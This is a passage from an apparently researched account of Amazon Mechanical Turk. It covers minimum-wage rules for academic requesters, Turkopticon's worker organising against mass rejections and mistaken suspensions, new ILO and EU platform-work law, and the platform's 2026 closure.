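Researchers who said they could not afford the minimum wage had few cheaper options. Keith and colleagues report that commercial survey companies charged about $6 to $8 per participant for a thirty-minute survey. At $7.25 an hour, the same survey on Mechanical Turk would have cost $4.35 to $5.26, including Amazon's fee of 20 to 45 percent. At the Massachusetts minimum it would have cost $6.60 to $7.98, about the same as the survey companies.

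### Whose minimum wage?

Basing the wage on the requester's location was practical because researchers knew their own minimum wage and did not need to find out where each worker lived. It also prevented American universities from cutting costs by recruiting in poorer countries.

But the rule could require different pay for the same work. In 2017, a worker in Ohio would have been due $11 an hour from a lab in Boston but $7.25 from a lab in a state where the federal minimum applied. A lab in a country with a low minimum wage or none could also follow the rule and still pay American workers very little.

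Under the Dynamo guidelines, by contrast, a requester whose task was open to workers worldwide should "pay the same wage in India as they do in Indiana", but a fair local wage was acceptable if the task was open only to people in emerging economies. An American researcher who recruited only in India and paid a fair local wage could therefore satisfy the workers' guidelines while breaking the 2018 rule. This exception protected Indian workers from being priced out of such studies, but it also gave researchers a reason to exclude Americans.

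Workers had no single view on a minimum wage. In her 2025 chapter, Irani writes that well-meaning employers, including academics, wanted quick answers to questions such as what a good minimum wage would be. She says that "broadly legitimate answers to such questions simply did not exist" and that asking without first building trust could set off the "mega-drama" that workers dreaded. She thought workers could reach a common position only by organising.

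This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the article she co-wrote that workers had requested a minimum wage. Some clearly had, but the 171 who signed the guidelines could not decide for tens of thousands of others. The case for the rule therefore has to rest mainly on what researchers owe the people who work for them, which doesn't depend on workers agreeing on a figure. Workers can also still ask for more than the minimum.

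### What researchers did

Few researchers reported what they paid. Of the 703 papers that Shmueli and colleagues examined, published between 2015 and 2020, 122 discussed payment. The share rose from 7 percent in 2015 to 21 percent in 2017, before the article appeared, then fell to 13 percent in 2018 and was 23 percent in 2020. Fewer papers gave enough detail to work out an hourly wage, because the count included those that gave only the price per task. Reporting was more common in organisational research, where Keith and colleagues found a payment amount for 46 percent of 250 Mechanical Turk samples.

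Journals and conferences could put more pressure on researchers than an article could. A commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings urged journal editors to publish only studies that paid participants an ethical rate. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, moved some way towards this with its 2024 checklist for authors, which stated that people who collect or label data should receive at least the minimum wage in the country of the data collector. That closely resembles the 2018 rule, although "country" would let a Boston lab pay the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour instead of the higher state minimum. The checklist also relied on authors to describe their own conduct honestly.

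Silberman later tried a public promise instead, the Crowdsourcing Wage Pledge. Johnston, Silberman and Woodcock describe it in *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* as a prototype website where researchers could commit to a minimum hourly wage for a particular project. Most academics who responded to surveys in 2018 and 2021 said they were willing to make such a commitment, but their answers did not bind them, and those who cared about pay were probably more likely to respond. Johnston and colleagues wanted researchers to pay more rather than boycott Mechanical Turk, because a boycott would take income from people who relied on it. They reported that wages had not meaningfully increased despite growing awareness of the problem.

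## What did worker organising achieve after Dynamo?

Fair-pay guidelines affected only the researchers who chose to follow them and did not change Amazon's rules. In 2019 Irani set out to turn Turkopticon, the site where Turkers reviewed requesters, into a worker-run organisation that could take demands to Amazon. By the time Mechanical Turk closed, the group had got many suspended workers' accounts restored, but it had not changed the rules on rejection.

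The fullest account is Irani's 2025 chapter on the project. She co-founded the site, raised the money for the change and worked with the organising committee from the start. A worker organiser reviewed the chapter. Irani says she held back some information to avoid putting organisers at a disadvantage. She is open about the defeats but says little about disagreements within the group.

### From review site to worker-led group

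About 20,000 workers a month used Turkopticon at its peak. Irani and Silberman had hoped that sharing reviews would build solidarity, but after ten years it had not led to any organised struggle over the conditions workers were reporting. The volunteers who maintained the site kept burning out. Irani also thought Amazon had come to rely on them, because workers who warned and helped each other were doing a job Amazon had neglected. She was tired of her own unpaid work propping up a harmful system.

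Irani found a grant to rebuild Turkopticon's software so that workers could maintain it, and to hire an organiser. The team invited everyone who had contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops on its future, and forty workers took part. The group spent the money on training Turkers and their allies instead of hiring an organiser, since Turkers knew best how their scattered workforce behaved. The Employee Rights Center, a San Diego worker centre, mentored them. It also handled the finances, because the university was poorly set up to pay workers.

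Several participants formed a core committee, with workers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Venezuela. Allies such as Irani joined the discussions, but only Turkers could vote on key decisions. Sherry Stanley, who had started on Mechanical Turk while living in rural West Virginia without transport, became the first Turker to serve as lead organiser, and Krystal Kauffman succeeded her. *Managed by code* (2023), Turkopticon's report on workers' problems, calls the organisation "not a union, but a worker-led group".

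Handing over the software was harder. The committee moved the site from university servers to ones it controlled, and Irani recruited two Turkers to learn web programming from a master's student. They soon found that running the site required several programming languages and knowledge of servers that took years to acquire. Irani then hired two undergraduates to try rebuilding it with off-the-shelf tools. The cheap tools suited online shops and paid content better than a review database, and the one that was flexible enough cost too much.

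Volunteer engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist network, eventually maintained the code under the committee's direction, so workers governed Turkopticon but still depended on outsiders to keep it running. The committee also asked better-paid technology workers for regular donations, because Turkers lost income whenever they stopped working to organise.

### The campaign against mass rejections

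In 2020 the committee surveyed Turkers about the problems they most wanted to fix. It avoided divisive questions, such as what the minimum wage should be, and looked for an issue workers already agreed on. The overwhelming majority of respondents said mass rejections, in which a requester refused a large batch of work at once, were unfair and had to stop. The organisers expected a campaign against mass rejections to build the relationships they needed for harder questions.

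Stanley had experienced a mass rejection herself. She did about 80 simple HITs for one requester, then waited to see whether the work would be approved. When she next checked her dashboard, it showed more than 80 rejections. Neither the requester nor Amazon answered her messages, and she found on Turkopticon that many other workers had received the same treatment.

Rejections often cost workers little pay, but the damage to their approval rates could last for months. Many Turkers tried to stay at 99 percent to keep access to better work. Maintaining that rate takes 99 approvals for every rejection, so 80 rejections take 7,920 approvals to offset. One worker quoted in *Managed by code* had fallen to 96 percent after 57 rejections and still needed about 5,000 approved tasks to get back to 99. Another had completed thousands of tasks over six months without a rejection, but their rate had not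 recovered either.

The organisers consulted several worker forums and some friendly requesters, then published a petition in 2021. They asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could affect a worker's approval rate when a requester rejected everything, and suggested a limit of ten a day. Further rejections would not affect the rate, but the rejected work would still go unpaid. They also asked Amazon to work on solutions with a coalition of worker forums.

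Suppose a worker has 990 approvals from 1,000 tasks, a rate of 99 percent, and a requester rejects another 80 tasks in one day. The rate falls to 990 out of 1,080, or 91.7 percent. With the cap, it would fall to 990 out of 1,010, or 98.0 percent, and the worker would need 990 more approvals, rather than 7,920, to return to 99 percent. For a worker with 99,000 approvals from 100,000 tasks, the same 80 rejections would barely change the rate, which would be 98.9 percent without the cap and 99.0 percent with it.

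The cap would therefore have helped people with short work histories most, though not complete beginners. *Managed by code* quotes a newcomer who had about eight tasks rejected by one requester within a day or so of joining, and all of those rejections would still have counted. A requester could also have avoided the limit by spreading rejections over several days.

This was a modest demand. Requesters could still have kept rejected work without paying for it, so they would still have had a financial incentive to reject it. The petition accepted that some workers did bad work and deserved rejection. It also argued that requesters, especially new ones, would benefit because workers would no longer avoid them for fear of a mass rejection.

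Over three years, Amazon staff corresponded and met with the committee but made no commitment. Krista Pawloski, another organiser, recalled in 2023 that the organisers had collected a few thousand signatures. They brought a Turker to one meeting. Her approval rate had fallen so far that she could no longer work on the site. According to Pawloski, Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but said it could not remove them from workers' records. Amazon ran the system that held those records, so the obstacle was probably policy rather than a technical limit.

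In 2022 a requester called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. Workers lost about $700 in pay, and it would take nearly seven million approved tasks to offset that many rejections and maintain a 99 percent approval rate. Six months later, according to the organisers, Amazon representatives acknowledged that a coding error in the task had caused the rejections. One representative asked whether the organisers knew what name AI Insights was now using. Amazon still refused to compensate the workers for their lost pay or their damaged approval rates.

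Irani concedes that the campaign did not win its demands, but argues that it strengthened workers' relationships with each other and with their allies, and taught them much about how Amazon operated. The AI Insights case supports the claim about learning, since the organisers found that Amazon could admit a requester was at fault and still do nothing for the workers.

### Getting suspended workers back

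Turkopticon had more success with individual cases. In an October 2026 essay for In These Times, *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, Pawloski writes that the group had helped more than 1,000 Turkers fix mistaken suspensions over the past few years. Suspended workers lost their income and sometimes the earnings still in their accounts. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work* describes one episode in which about 30 workers told Turkopticon they had lost access. Pawloski, who was among them, estimated she had up to $200 in her account.

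Irani (2026), in *Algorithms of Suspicion*, traces many suspensions to Amazon's assumption that each account belonged to one person and each person had one account, which she calls "one login, one body". In one case, Amazon suspended a mother and son who both worked from home, because they shared an internet connection. Amazon later explained that it was trying to stop people from taking the same academic study twice. It did not respond to the mother's appeal, and reinvestigated only after Turkopticon took up her case. She lost two weeks of earnings and received a $10 gift card, which would cover only five hours of work even at $2 an hour.

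Amazon rejected many applicants from India without explanation, so some Indian workers broke the rule by sharing one account, working on it around the clock and dividing the pay. Irani does not think this should count as fraud, because they were sharing access that Amazon had denied them.

Moving house could also make a worker's account look suspicious, because their recorded address might no longer match the location of their internet connection. Workers could not always update the address. One told Turkopticon that Amazon still listed them in Virginia sixteen months after they had moved to California.

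Irani inferred Amazon's methods partly from its patents and from talks about Fraud Detector, a product it sold to other companies. These sources show what Amazon had considered or could do, but not exactly what it did on Mechanical Turk. Her economic explanation involves less guesswork. Amazon lost a sale if it wrongly blocked a shopper, but it had more workers than it needed and could suspend one at almost no cost.

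She proposes changing this by making platforms pay for their mistakes. They could estimate a worker's lost wages from past earnings, then add compensation for distress and the time spent getting the account back. She also wants workers to be able to see and correct the data held about them, and lawmakers to stop exempting fraud detection from transparency rules. A California law on disputes in online marketplaces, for example, requires written grounds for a suspension but lets companies withhold information if disclosing it would hinder fraud prevention.

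The casework depended on regular contact with Amazon, which was itself an achievement. Kauffman wrote in 2024 that Turkopticon sent Amazon's staff a weekly report on badly rated requesters and asked them to clarify new policies for workers. But this contact also brought back one of the problems that had led Irani to change Turkopticon. The group was again doing support work that Amazon should have done, and requesters now also came to it for help with their accounts.

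### What the law allowed

Demands about approval rates were legally safer for Turkers than demands about pay. Unlike employees, contractors who negotiated a common pay rate risked accusations of price fixing under US antitrust law. The petition set no price, so it probably carried much less risk.

Turkers could have gone to court to argue that they were employees, perhaps of Amazon and the requester jointly. Irani thinks this would have been more complicated than the cases Uber drivers brought, because Turkers worked for so many requesters. Such cases can take years or decades.

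In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted a treaty that would remove some of these obstacles. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies to online work and to workers of any employment status, although countries may exclude limited categories. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling and content moderation among the jobs it covers. Countries that ratify the treaty must recognise platform workers' right to collective bargaining. De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, reads this as including contractors in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*.

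The treaty does less for contractors' pay. Countries must guarantee employees the minimum wage, but need only "give consideration" to it for contractors. Platforms would have to explain automated decisions that cut off a worker's access and review suspensions on request, with some human involvement. These rules could have helped the mother and son. They probably would not have stopped mass rejections, because the treaty protects pay that is due under a law or contract, and Amazon's agreement let requesters refuse to pay for work that did not satisfy them.

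Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) notes that the treaty binds only countries that ratify it. It takes effect a year after the second ratification, so June 2027 at the earliest. The United States, where most Turkers lived, voted against it.

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive also covers crowdworkers on platforms for very small tasks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the directive includes measures for deciding whether a platform worker is an employee. Workers also gain rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions.

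Member states had until 2 December 2026, two months after Mechanical Turk closed, to write the directive into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that four countries had met the deadline. Crowdworkers in the other 23 countries were still waiting for the directive to become national law.

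### Beyond Mechanical Turk

Turkopticon had begun to look beyond Amazon before the closure. By 2024 companies were getting much of their AI training data through other platforms, and many Turkers worked on several of them. That May, Kauffman announced that the group would support data workers worldwide. Its organisers joined the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which content moderators and data labellers research their own working conditions. The project has participants from Kenya, Venezuela and the Syrian refugee community in Lebanon.

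Irani concluded from these years that it was impractical to begin by asking whether Turkers needed a union, because of antitrust law and because the question left out what workers wanted to do together. She preferred to ask which problems were pressing and which ones workers wanted to tackle now. Researchers could then contribute money, technical help and contacts without speaking for workers. Irani (2025), in *Deepening Worker Power Over AI*, a talk at a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, offered researchers four principles for such work: "relationality, response-ability, accountability, and generosity".

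Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026. News of the closure broke on 25 August, giving workers and requesters about five weeks' notice. In its notice, Amazon said only that the decision followed an "assessment". Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that only a fraction of users saw the notice at first, and that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from each other. Amazon emailed workers two days after the news broke to thank them and ask them to update their payment details.

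When Mechanical Turk closed, Turkopticon lost much of what it had built around the site. Its half a million reviews described requesters on a marketplace that no longer existed, and its contacts at Amazon could not help workers on other platforms. Irani appears to have made no public comment on the closure. Pawloski told CNBC that Mechanical Turk had been declining for years as Amazon invested less in it and workers moved to competitors. She said some people still worked there nearly full time and were worried.

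In her own essay, she called the end "bittersweet, but not unexpected". Dozens of Turkers had contacted her when they heard, and they laughed about their favourite jobs. Hers had been helping train AI to find brick kilns in satellite images so that investigators could track child labour. Kauffman was angrier and accused technology companies of building businesses on exploited workers and then walking away. She called on Americans to press their representatives about the people behind AI systems, who still had no comprehensive federal protection.
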